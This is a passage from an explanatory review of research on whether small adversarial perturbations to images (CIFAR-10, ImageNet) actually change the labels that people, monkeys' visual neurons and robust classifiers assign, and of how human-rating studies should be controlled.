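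They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree and because it includes images close to the boundaries between classes. They argue that models should be trained to match the whole distribution of human answers. If 65% of people see a horse and 35% a dog, a model should give roughly those probabilities. Models trained this way averaged 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.5% for models trained on single labels.

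Using this approach on perturbed images would keep information that a majority vote discards, but it would require dozens of judgments per image. It would also require a "none of these" option, which CIFAR-10H doesn't have. Diochnos and colleagues make a similar point about perturbed images shown briefly, for which "I do not know" is a plausible answer.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned the judgments into a score for each image. If η(x) gives the share of people choosing each class and c(x) is the dataset's label, the score is:

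$$1-[\eta(x)]_{c(x)}+\max_{y'\neq c(x)}[\eta(x)]_{y'}$$

It is 0 if everyone gives the dataset's label, 1 if another class is as popular as that label, and 2 if everyone agrees on another class. For the invented horse, it rises from 0 before the attack to 1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.3 afterwards.

More than 80% of the real test images score below 0.1, meaning over 90% of people gave each one the dataset's label. But about 2%, or 200 images, score above 0.7, the value for a 65–35 split. Many people already see a resemblance to another class in these images, so an attack doesn't have to create one. A small perturbation might still not change the other people's answers, because disagreement between people doesn't show how much the pixels would have to change.

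Models also have trouble with disputed images. Zhang and Evans found that the images that leading robust models misclassified had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. When one robust model abstained on the 2% of images with the highest scores, its ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%, and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%.

These figures imply that the model classified about 120 of the 200 most disputed images correctly before the attack, but only about 30 under attack. These images are very easy to attack, but they account for only about 170 of the model's roughly 4,050 robust errors. Declining to answer would also be harder in practice, because the researchers chose the images using human judgments that a deployed model wouldn't have.

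The 200 images can't account for most of Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid ones either. Even if all 200 were among the 727, more than 500 others must have come from photographs that people had found less ambiguous before the attack. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different raters and rules.

Zhang and Evans also estimated a limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 using the error-region definition. A model that misclassifies some ordinary images has regions of error, and an attacker only needs to push other images into them. For models with at least 8% ordinary error, an earlier type of estimate that ignored labels gave a limit of about 90%. When Zhang and Evans required the errors to fall on images with labels about as disputed as those of the images robust models misclassify, the limit dropped to about 82%. This limit comes from the model's own mistakes, so it doesn't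 apply to a perfect classifier. It also doesn't cover the 2024 leader, whose ordinary error of 6.3% is below the 8% minimum.

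## What human agreement with a model's label shows

Suppose an attack changes a model's answer for a photograph of a horse from "horse" to "dog", and most people who see the perturbed photograph also answer "dog". The perturbation may have turned the horse into a dog, but people could agree with the model for other reasons too:

- **The perturbation changed what they see.** They would have seen a horse before the attack, and now they see a dog.
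- **The photograph already contained both objects.** A dog was standing next to the horse, so "dog" would have been an acceptable answer all along.
- **The photograph was unclear before the attack.** Some people would have answered "dog" anyway.
- **The list of answers invited a guess.** People couldn't make out the animal, and "dog" seemed more likely than "truck" or "ship".

The benchmark's assumption about labels fails only if the perturbation changed what people see. If "dog" was a reasonable answer before the perturbation, counting it as a mistake may be unfair, but the problem is the dataset's label, not the perturbation budget. The hand-edited MNIST digits are the clearest case of a real change, because people read nearly all the original digits correctly and agreed on a different digit after the edits. The experiments on photographs are harder to interpret.

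### Objects that were already in the picture

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, on images from 20 classes. The attack took at most ten steps of 0.001, so no colour value changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 of 255 levels if values run from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five online workers then judged each adversarial image, apparently without a time limit, answering yes or no to whether the network's new label was relevant to it.

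At least four of the five workers said yes for 22% of the images. Counting those answers as correct would lower the network's error under attack from 92.04% to 76.78%.

However, people often accepted the network's mistakes on unperturbed images. Stock and Cisse ran the same test on validation images that the network had misclassified, and their figures imply that for 58% of these images, at least four of five workers accepted the network's answer. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even when several things are visible. A picture labelled "airliner" usually also shows a wing, and "wing" is a separate ImageNet class.

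One adversarial image shows a jeep with a red cross on it, which the network calls an ambulance after the attack. Stock and Cisse explain that the perturbation shifted the network's attention towards the cross. A person might well have accepted "ambulance" for the original photograph, but nobody asked the workers about the new label on the unperturbed image. The workers also didn't say whether "jeep" still fitted the perturbed image. The 22% therefore includes every image for which the new label was already acceptable, and because the perturbations were so small, such images could make up most of the 22%.

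A second test showed workers only the parts of each adversarial image that had most influenced the network's answer. Agreement rose to 31%, although the perturbations were the same. The cropping sometimes drew attention to a real object, such as a tripod, and sometimes removed the surroundings, so that a label like "torch" or "honeycomb" became plausible.

This explanation probably matters less for CIFAR-10, which has only ten quite distinct classes, than for ImageNet with its thousand.

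### A glimpse of a cat

People classify clear photographs almost perfectly if they have enough time, so a small effect of a perturbation is hard to measure. Elsayed and colleagues made the task harder by showing each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random black-and-white pattern. The 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and saw images about 15 cm wide. They pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

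The researchers computed the perturbations against ten networks at once, after adding a filter that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. The perturbation limit was 32/255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which kept its size and texture but broke its alignment with the image. On two networks that the attack had not used, the normal perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down ones changed less than 1.5% of the answers.

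People also made more mistakes with the normal perturbations. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed images than on unperturbed ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment and reports a difference from the controls of 4 to 9 percentage points.

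In another part of the experiment, neither answer offered was correct. For example, participants saw an airplane with a perturbation of 40/255 towards "dog" and had to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance in all three groups of classes. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it wouldn't favor one wrong answer over the other. But the participants couldn't answer "airplane", so the result doesn't show that anyone saw a dog. And the bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

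Elsayed and colleagues write that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original class. As evidence, they mostly rely on readers looking at the printed examples. Their one reported test with longer viewing was an email survey of 13 people about one image of a spider, which people had often mistaken for a snake when they saw it briefly.

Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat and dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the normal perturbations and 8.9% with the upside-down ones, so a small effect remained at 32/255. They suggest that the normal perturbations may have hidden the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. With only two buttons, a person who can no longer tell which animal is shown will press the wrong one about half the time.

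A brief view makes every photograph unclear, but some are unclear to begin with. Elsayed and colleagues show a picture of a cat that already looks rather like a dog. They judge that a perturbation of only 8/255 makes it look more like a dog, even after a long look. They didn't use this picture in the experiment and say that it is not typical, but it shows that an attack can change how a photograph looks even when the photograph was already unclear. The useful measurement is therefore how many more people answer "dog" after the attack than before.

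### Which picture looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues also looked for effects of much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The photographs were 256 pixels wide, and about 390 people took part online in each of three experiments:

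- In the first, the attack had made one picture of, say, a cat more cat-like to the networks and the other less cat-like. People tended to choose the first, but the perturbation might just have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
- In the second, one perturbation aimed at a different class, and the other was its mirror image. People favoured the targeted version. It was also more visibly distorted, although a further test indicated that people weren't choosing by distortion.
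- In the third, the two perturbations aimed at two different classes. For example, people might see two versions of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. The same pair drew different answers depending on which class the question named, so a general difference in image quality can't explain the result.

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people in the third experiment chose the version predicted by the attack on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the attack had not used chose it on 85.3%. If people noticed a difference on a share p of the trials, always chose the predicted version on those, and guessed on the rest, they would choose the predicted version with probability (1 + p)/2 overall. Under these assumptions, p is 4% for people and about 71% for the network. People's bias toward the predicted version grew with the budget. Averaged over all four budgets,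 it was about 5 to 7 points above chance in the second and third experiments and 3 to 5 in the first.

Even a much larger bias would not mean that the label had changed, because comparing pictures and classifying one are different tasks. If s_c(x) is how strongly picture x resembles class c to some person, the two tasks are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Classify } x:&\quad \text{answer } \arg\max_{c}\, s_c(x)\\
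\text{Compare } x_1 \text{ and } x_2:&\quad \text{choose } x_1 \text{ if } s_{\text{cat}}(x_1)>s_{\text{cat}}(x_2)
\end{aligned}$$

Two versions of the omelette image might both score 90 for "omelette", while one scores 3 for "cat" and the other scores 2. A person who could notice the difference would always choose the one with the higher cat score as more cat-like, but would still call both images omelettes.

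Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether the perturbations changed the apparent class by having people classify single perturbed images. People made relatively few errors even at 16/255, and the researchers concluded that the class had not changed. Their study, which reports that people are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, is therefore also good evidence for keeping the original label, at least on photographs of this size. It is weaker evidence for CIFAR-10, whose images have one sixty-fourth as many pixels.

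The effect on people also depends on which network is used to make the perturbation. In a direct comparison at 16/255, people chose perturbations made with a self-attention network more often than those made with a convolutional network. Self-attention is the main operation in transformers, while convolutional networks apply small local filters across the image. The perturbations from the self-attention network followed the edges of objects more closely. An attack on a different kind of network, such as a robust one, might therefore affect people more.

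### Answers that invite a guess

Some of the strongest claims about human agreement with networks come from experiments in which people had to pick a label from a list. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight of these experiments online, each with 200 or 400 participants. In most of them, participants learned that a machine had given the images surprising labels and had to guess those labels. In every experiment, more than 80% of participants matched the machine more often than chance.

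Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure says little about how often people agreed. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a participant counted as agreeing after matching the machine on just two images. Half of those who matched it on one image counted too. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average share of matching answers instead:

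| Images | Choice of answers | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 artificial patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
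| 8 images resembling television static | Pick the image that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered handwritten digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a noisy patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 computer-generated objects with altered textures | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance throughout, but in the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on even half of the images.

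Most of these images have little in common with the perturbed photographs in a robustness benchmark. The artificial patterns and the static never showed a real object, so they had no original label. The attack on the photographs put visible noise in a corner and left the main object unchanged. The digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed, and people weren't allowed to choose the original digit, so their answers can't show whether they still saw it.

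Zhou and Firestone doubt that their finding extends to tiny changes spread across a whole image. In one example, such a perturbation makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, and they don't think people could see the gibbon even if they had to choose from a list. They also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A network's output can't show this difference because the network must always pick a label.

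Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much agreement depended on the labels offered. They showed 200 people ten of the artificial patterns with four labels for each, including the network's. For half of the participants, the other three labels were random, and agreement was 49.8%. For the rest, the researchers chose labels that shared some obvious feature with the pattern. For example, one pattern has a bright orange curve and the network labels it a volcano, so the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this group was 28.5%; guessing would give 25%. The network was more than 99% confident in its answers with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

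Agreement also depended on the choice of images. When the researchers replaced the most convincing pattern for each label with the least convincing one, agreement dropped from well above chance to below it, although the network was equally confident about both. People did no better than chance on any of the static-like images that the researchers made themselves with a standard attack. In a final experiment, the researchers chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and agreement was again below chance when the alternatives were similar. People therefore don't necessarily read an image the way networks do, even when it fools many networks.

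These results bear on the CIFAR-10 studies, even though the pictures were very different. Bartoldson and colleagues' raters had to choose one of ten classes, and Fort's lecture audience chose from a short list. If an attack blurs a horse into a brown animal with four legs, "deer" and "dog" are the obvious guesses, and a network trained on the same ten classes may well give one of them too. Two people could then quite often give the same wrong answer as the network without seeing a clear deer or dog. However, the limited choice of answers can't explain why the raters recognised many of the original photographs but failed on the perturbed versions, so the attack had changed something about those images, even if only how clear they were.

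### Noticing a perturbation and seeing another class

People may also mean different things when they say that a perturbation is visible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether each of a series of bird photographs, 224 pixels wide, had been perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one unperturbed and the others perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, they saw examples of perturbed and unperturbed images.

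People almost always missed the perturbation at 1/255. Most noticed it at 4/255, and at 8/255 they detected it more than 80% of the time. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too obvious to count as successful attacks. But they didn't ask participants to identify the bird in the picture, so the survey doesn't measure how often the class changed.

The class could also change without anyone noticing a perturbation. If an attack turned a horse into a convincing deer, a person who had never seen the original might think the picture was untouched.

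Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, keep the two questions apart in their definition of a successful attack without a distance limit. An original image x and its altered version x′ must meet both of these conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Same class:}&\quad \mathrm{top}(x')=\mathrm{top}(x)\\
\text{Hard to notice:}&\quad |m'-m|\leq\Delta
\end{aligned}$$

Here top(x) is the label people most often give image x. The values m and m′ are people's average ratings of how modified the original and altered images look, and Δ is the largest difference allowed between them. A robustness benchmark needs only the first condition, although Fort wrote that current benchmarks are based on the assumption that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible.

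Detection rates also vary between studies. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that process both images and text. It reports that people flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and perturbed photographs of faces side by side. They did no better than chance at 4/255, a level at which most people in the bird survey noticed the perturbation. The attacks, photographs and questions all differed, so the budget alone doesn't determine what people notice.

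### The controls a decisive study needs

To show that perturbations within 8/255 change labels, a study would have to rule out the other reasons for agreement on the same images. The main photograph studies each include some of the necessary controls:

| Study | Unperturbed versions | Control perturbation | Way to reject every class | Display | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and Cisse | Only images the network already got wrong | None | Yes, by answering "no" | Workers' own screens | 5 per image |
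| Elsayed and colleagues | Yes | Upside-down perturbation | No | 15 cm wide, seen from 61 cm | 38 in total |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired images | Only in attention checks | Mirrored perturbation in one experiment | No | Participants' own screens | About 390 per experiment |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Yes | None | No | Raters' own screens | 3 people and GPT-4 |

People should label the unperturbed photographs under the same conditions. If 10% answer "dog" before the attack and 70% after it, the perturbation accounts for 60 percentage points. This comparison controls for photographs that were already unclear or already contained a dog. It works best if nobody sees both versions of a photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues' three raters each labelled both versions of all 2,629 photographs (5,258 images), so they may have recognised some perturbed horses because they had seen the unperturbed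 versions.

**Random noise of equal size.** A third group should see the photographs with random changes as large as those made by the attack. If people fail just as often on these, the attack has only made the picture harder to see. The noise should match the attack's average change as well as its maximum, since two perturbations within 8/255 can differ greatly in total size. A flipped perturbation would also be useful because it keeps the attack's texture. But it can't replace the noise, because it may be less visible than the original, as Veerabadran and colleagues found.

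Offering a "none of these" answer would separate deceptive images from ambiguous ones. People should also be able to name more than one class, in case the photograph shows two objects. Those who choose "none of these" could then make a forced choice among the classes. Their guesses would still be informative, because the model also has to pick a class, but they wouldn't count as evidence that the label had changed.

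The study should fix and state the display size and viewing distance, and report whether the software smoothed the image when enlarging it. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to the 15 cm that Elsayed and colleagues used has pixels almost 5 mm wide. It may look like a pattern of coloured squares up close but be easy to recognise from across the room.

Raters should come from outside the research team and shouldn't know which images an attack has altered or what label the model gave. Fazlija and colleagues also recommend testing raters for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, and calculating in advance how many people the study needs. An earlier version of their design, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), called for at least 600 people for each combination of attack and model, but it measured whether people noticed the change, not which class they saw.

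The number of raters per image matters too. Suppose people in general are evenly split between "horse" and "dog" on a picture, and the study requires 70% agreement to change a label. With 10 raters, the study would wrongly accept "dog" as the new label about 17% of the time. With 20 raters this falls to 6%, and with 50 to about 0.3%.

Having 50 people judge each of three versions of the 2,629 images would take about 394,000 judgments, fewer than the 511,400 that Peterson and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10H. A random sample of 500 images would take only 75,000. If the share of changed labels is near the 28% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported, that sample would estimate it to within about four percentage points.

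## Whether robust models err in the way people do

Apart from Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the experiments on photographs mostly used perturbations made against standard models, and those changed people's answers only slightly. The failures on a robustness leaderboard, however, come from attacks on robust models. If robust models rely on the same parts of a picture as people do, an attack that changes a model's answer from "horse" to "dog" should often change a person's answer too. Label changes should also make up a larger share of failures as models improve, because fewer perturbations would fool only the model.

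Even if changed labels accounted for a rising share of models' failures, that wouldn't be enough to confirm that robust models err in the way people do. Suppose that, whichever model the attack targets, its failures include 500 images that no longer fit their labels. If an older model fails on 5,000 images and a newer one on 2,000, the share rises from 10% to 25% only because the newer model makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Better evidence comes from comparing how perturbations made against different models affect people.

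### What an attack has to change

A hypothetical network could tell horses from dogs in two ways. It could use the shape of the head and legs, where the colour values in the two kinds of picture differ by about 100 of 255 levels. It could also use a faint texture across the whole picture, where the values differ by only 4 levels. The texture is just as reliable as the shape on ordinary photographs because it is spread over so many values.

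An attacker who can change each value by up to 8 levels can shift the texture by twice the difference between the classes, but can shift the shape by only 8% of the difference in shape. A standard model that relies on the texture will therefore answer "dog", while people, who never noticed the texture, still see a horse. In *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to features like this texture, which predict the class well but are brittle and mean nothing to people.

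Adversarial training makes the texture useless because the attack keeps reversing it in the training images, so the network has to rely on the shape. An attack on this network must alter the head and legs, for example by changing pixels a few levels to darken an ear or lengthen a muzzle. It will succeed mainly on photographs where the shape was already nearly ambiguous, and people may also find the result less like a horse.

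There is some support for this account. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones, and that these features tend to align better with human perception. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used networks to predict activity in areas of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations that disrupted one standard network's predictions often failed to disrupt another's. Perturbations made with robust networks generalized better and changed the images in visually meaningful ways. But the experiment measured the effects on other models' predictions, not on people.

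The account is also incomplete, because adversarial training removes features that a small perturbation can reverse but doesn't ensure that people use the ones that remain. For example, the amount of ink in a handwritten digit is hard to change with a small perturbation, but people don't identify digits by their amount of ink. Researchers therefore need to measure whether robust models and people use the same features.

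### Visual neurons in a monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked the visual system of a monkey directly. They recorded from 21 sites in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. For each site i they looked for the perturbation that changed its response r most:

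$$s_i(x,\varepsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|$$

The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they used a robust network as a substitute. The network's links to the 21 sites initially had random weights. The researchers made perturbations against the network, showed the monkey each perturbed image for 100 milliseconds, fitted the network to the recorded responses, and repeated the cycle with new images. The perturbations became more effective over six days. The effect of the smallest ones, with an ℓ2 length of 1, grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last. Random noise of the same length had much less effect.

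Guo and colleagues compared the monkey's brain with networks by dividing each response change by how much that brain site or network unit normally varies between photographs. Units in a standard network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound, since a better substitute model might have produced more effective perturbations.

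Each site responds more to some kinds of picture than to others. The researchers perturbed pictures from a site's least preferred class until it responded as strongly as it did to its most preferred pictures. For the example site, which responded weakly to dogs, this took a perturbation of length 2.5. The paper's text gives the average for all sites as slightly over 2.5, but a figure caption gives it as 4.0. At a length of 10, the perturbed pictures produced 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred pictures.

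These results show that small perturbations can strongly affect the visual brain, but they don't show that the monkey saw a different object. The pictures that produced the strongest responses usually didn't look like the site's preferred class. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why primate vision still seems so robust. It may be less robust than people think, or the brain may correct the errors of single sites by combining signals from many sites.

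### Changing the animal people see

A year later, James DiCarlo was also the senior researcher on a study of human observers, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made perturbations with four versions of the same ImageNet network, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The images were 224 pixels wide and came from nine broad classes of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs.

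The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of the nine classes without a time limit. The researchers used trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle to correct for careless answers. They concentrated on perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 30 because they had estimated that random noise up to that length does not change people's answers.

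Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people at these lengths. When perturbations of length 30 came from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

The 90% comes from an untargeted attack, which only tries to move the network away from the original class. People couldn't answer that they saw none of the nine animals. If the attack had made every picture unrecognisable and everyone had guessed, about 89% of answers (eight in nine) would also have been wrong. So this figure doesn't show whether people saw a different animal.

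The targeted attack is better evidence. The researchers chose another animal for each picture in advance, and with perturbations of length 30, people named that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the picture with a photograph of the chosen animal, within the same limit, had no effect. The attack also worked on photographs from other sources, succeeding 51% and 55% of the time. The researchers call these nearby images "wormholes" because a small change to the pixels leads a person to see a quite different category.

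This is the strongest evidence that attacks on robust models can change what people see, and it meets several of the requirements for a decisive study. The standard network's perturbations serve as a control of the same size, and the results with random noise show that people can tolerate random changes that large. An image needed judgments from only two people to be included, but the averages cover many images.

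The prediction that label change grows with robustness is less well supported. As expected, perturbations from the network trained at 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. But the network trained at 10 changed people's answers slightly less efficiently than the one trained at 3. Gaziv and colleagues suspect that some level of training is best for changing people's answers. More adversarial training therefore doesn't always bring a network's errors closer to people's.

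People also remained harder to fool than networks. Perturbations had to be about twice as long to cause as many errors in people as in a second network of the same type, trained separately so that the attack had no direct access to it.

### How large these perturbations are

RobustBench limits ImageNet perturbations to 4/255 for each colour value. A picture 224 pixels wide has 150,528 values, so the ℓ2 length of such a perturbation is at most

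$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1$$

Gaziv and colleagues therefore obtained their main results with perturbations about five times as long as the leaderboard's. The table puts the different lengths on one scale. Its last column shows how much each pixel value would change if the perturbation were spread evenly over the image.

| On a picture 224 pixels wide | ℓ2 length | Spread evenly |
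|---|---|---|
| Makes Guo and colleagues' example site respond to dogs as to its favourites | 2.5 | 1.6/255 |
| RobustBench's ImageNet limit | at most 6.1 | 4/255 |
| People name the chosen animal 10% of the time | about 9 | 5.9/255 |
| People name the chosen animal 60% of the time | 30 | 19.7/255 |
| Perturbations from standard models in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment | at most 48.7 | 32/255 |
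| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | about 130 | 85/255 |

The figure of 9 is approximate. Gaziv and colleagues report it for their most effective network, but they also report scores of 47 and 196 for two other methods, despite saying they searched only up to 30. If 9 is right, fewer than one in ten people would name the chosen animal when the perturbation is as long as RobustBench's limit allows.

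An ℓ2 limit also gives an attacker more freedom than the leaderboard's rule does at the same length, because it lets the attacker concentrate the change. A length of 30 is enough to turn 300 black pixels white, which would make a square about 17 pixels wide. The leaderboard's rule forbids this because no single value may move by more than 4 levels. Guo and colleagues point out that above a length of about 20, one can fool people by pasting in another object. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a length of 19.

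A length of 30 is thus small compared with the distance between photographs, but not small enough to make a change of class surprising. The effect depends surprisingly heavily on which network made the perturbation. Perturbations from a robust network made most people see a dog as something else, while perturbations of the same length from a standard network had almost no effect.

### Pictures that divide the models

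An attack on one robust model can show that people share some of its errors, but a fairer test would also look for errors they don't share. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, do this by making pictures on which two models disagree. Whatever people answer, at least one model must be wrong by the human label, so the researchers don't have to assume a correct label in advance. For models A and B and two classes a and b, the basic score to maximise is

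$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x)\,\}$$

Here p is the probability a model gives to a class. The score is high only if model A gives a high probability to one class and model B to the other. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the models' predictions differ strongly enough.

Golan and colleagues applied this to nine MNIST models and seven CIFAR-10 models, and asked people to rate how likely each class was to be present. People could give every class a low rating, so they didn't have to guess. The pictures usually looked meaningless when both models were standard networks, but when one of two CIFAR-10 networks was robust, the class it chose was easier to make out. Reznik and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier study, write that people in that study tended to agree with the robust model over a standard one, but often couldn't recognise anything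 in pictures on which two robust models disagreed.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model that best predicted people's ratings overall was a hybrid that learns what images in the dataset look like as well as how to classify them. The two robust models came next, and the hybrid had no advantage when only the controversial pictures were considered. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's average ratings did. Golan and colleagues conclude that a model can be robust within a large budget and still classify many pictures in ways that people would not.

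Unrecognisable pictures are a somewhat unfair test, because a classifier must choose a class even when the picture shows nothing. Reznik and colleagues avoided most of them by using an image generator trained on ImageNet. Its pictures contain object-like forms, though some are hard to describe. They made the pictures using this generator together with four robust ImageNet models, including Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L from the leaderboard.

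These four models agreed with people at about chance level, but that doesn't show they are poor models. People had to choose between the answers of two models that disagreed about a picture, so each response agreed with exactly one of them. The average over all four therefore has to be 50%, however good or bad the models are, and the reported scores of 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6% do average exactly that.

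The scores of individual models could have varied, however. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the four models, that model matched them about 86% of the time on its own pictures. So the experiment shows that none of the four was much more human-like than the others, but it can't show how much all four differ from people.

The more useful comparison uses 17 other robust models from RobustBench that played no part in making the pictures. On average, these models matched a person's answer 67.3% of the time, and the best matched 73.2%, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models clearly respond to something that people also use, but they are far from interchangeable with another person.

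Two robust models from this group agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, no more often than they agreed with people. Much of the disagreement with people seems to be particular to each model, because robust models that had all learned the same non-human features should have agreed with each other more often.

The 17 models provide another test of whether errors become more human-like as robustness improves. Their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, but Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between agreement with people and accuracy under a similar attack. A moderate relation could go undetected with only 17 models, but the result gives no reason to expect models with higher RobustBench scores to agree more with people.

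The comparison is biased because the researchers chose the pictures to make robust models disagree, and the 17 models compared are related to the ones used for this. They had no way to choose pictures that would make people disagree. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may have their own blind spots, which an attacker can't find without direct access to a person's vision.

The pictures weren't perturbed photographs, so they also lie outside the region that adversarial training covers. A model could therefore make the same errors as people within 4/255 of a photograph and still disagree with them about a strange picture from a generator. These results are evidence against the idea that robust models see as people do, but only weak evidence against the idea that perturbations within the budget can change the correct label.

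### The images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues move even further from ordinary photographs. They ask how varied the images are that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. On CIFAR-10 it consists of every possible image to which the network gives the class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident. They then measure how many independent directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

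$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

λⱼ is the variance of the samples along direction j. If the samples vary equally in three directions, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each direction had ten distinguishable settings, 10 directions would give 10¹⁰ combinations and 250 would give 10²⁵⁰. This is why Salvatore and colleagues describe the gap between networks and people as exponential.

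| Images | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | | about 10 | Photographs |
| Standard model | 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| Early robust model | 43.21% | 1,397 for dog to 3,016 for frog | Unrecognisable |
| Stronger robust model | 60.04% | 289 and 307 for the recognisable classes | Dog and horse recognisable |
| One of the best robust models | 71.07% | 80 for deer, 133 for dog, 140 for horse | All three recognisable |

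Robust models accept a much narrower range of images than standard ones, and the range tends to shrink as robust accuracy rises. But even the most robust models have an average ratio of about 250, about 25 times the ratio for the photographs. Most of their samples still look like noise. Networks also score far above photographs on a second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples.

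The exceptions fit the idea that robust models come to share some features with people. A search that starts from noise and only raises the network's confidence in "deer" can produce an image that looks like a deer. Dog and deer are also among the classes in the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues printed. The overlap may be a coincidence, since both groups printed only a few pictures, but one would expect label change to be most common towards classes that a robust model represents recognisably.

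The comparison between networks and people is not exact, because the figure of 10 describes only photographs in the dataset. People would also confidently recognise a cat in a drawing, a tinted photograph or a picture with noise added, so they must accept a wider range of images than the dataset contains. The sampling method probably widens the range for networks too, since each search starts from different noise and stops as soon as the network is confident enough. Some of the noise in the samples may be left over from the start.

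The 90% threshold is also strict for robust models, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test images they classify correctly. The set therefore leaves out many ordinary photographs that the model gets right. None of this is likely to explain away a 25-fold gap, but the gap doesn't measure how often people and robust models disagree.

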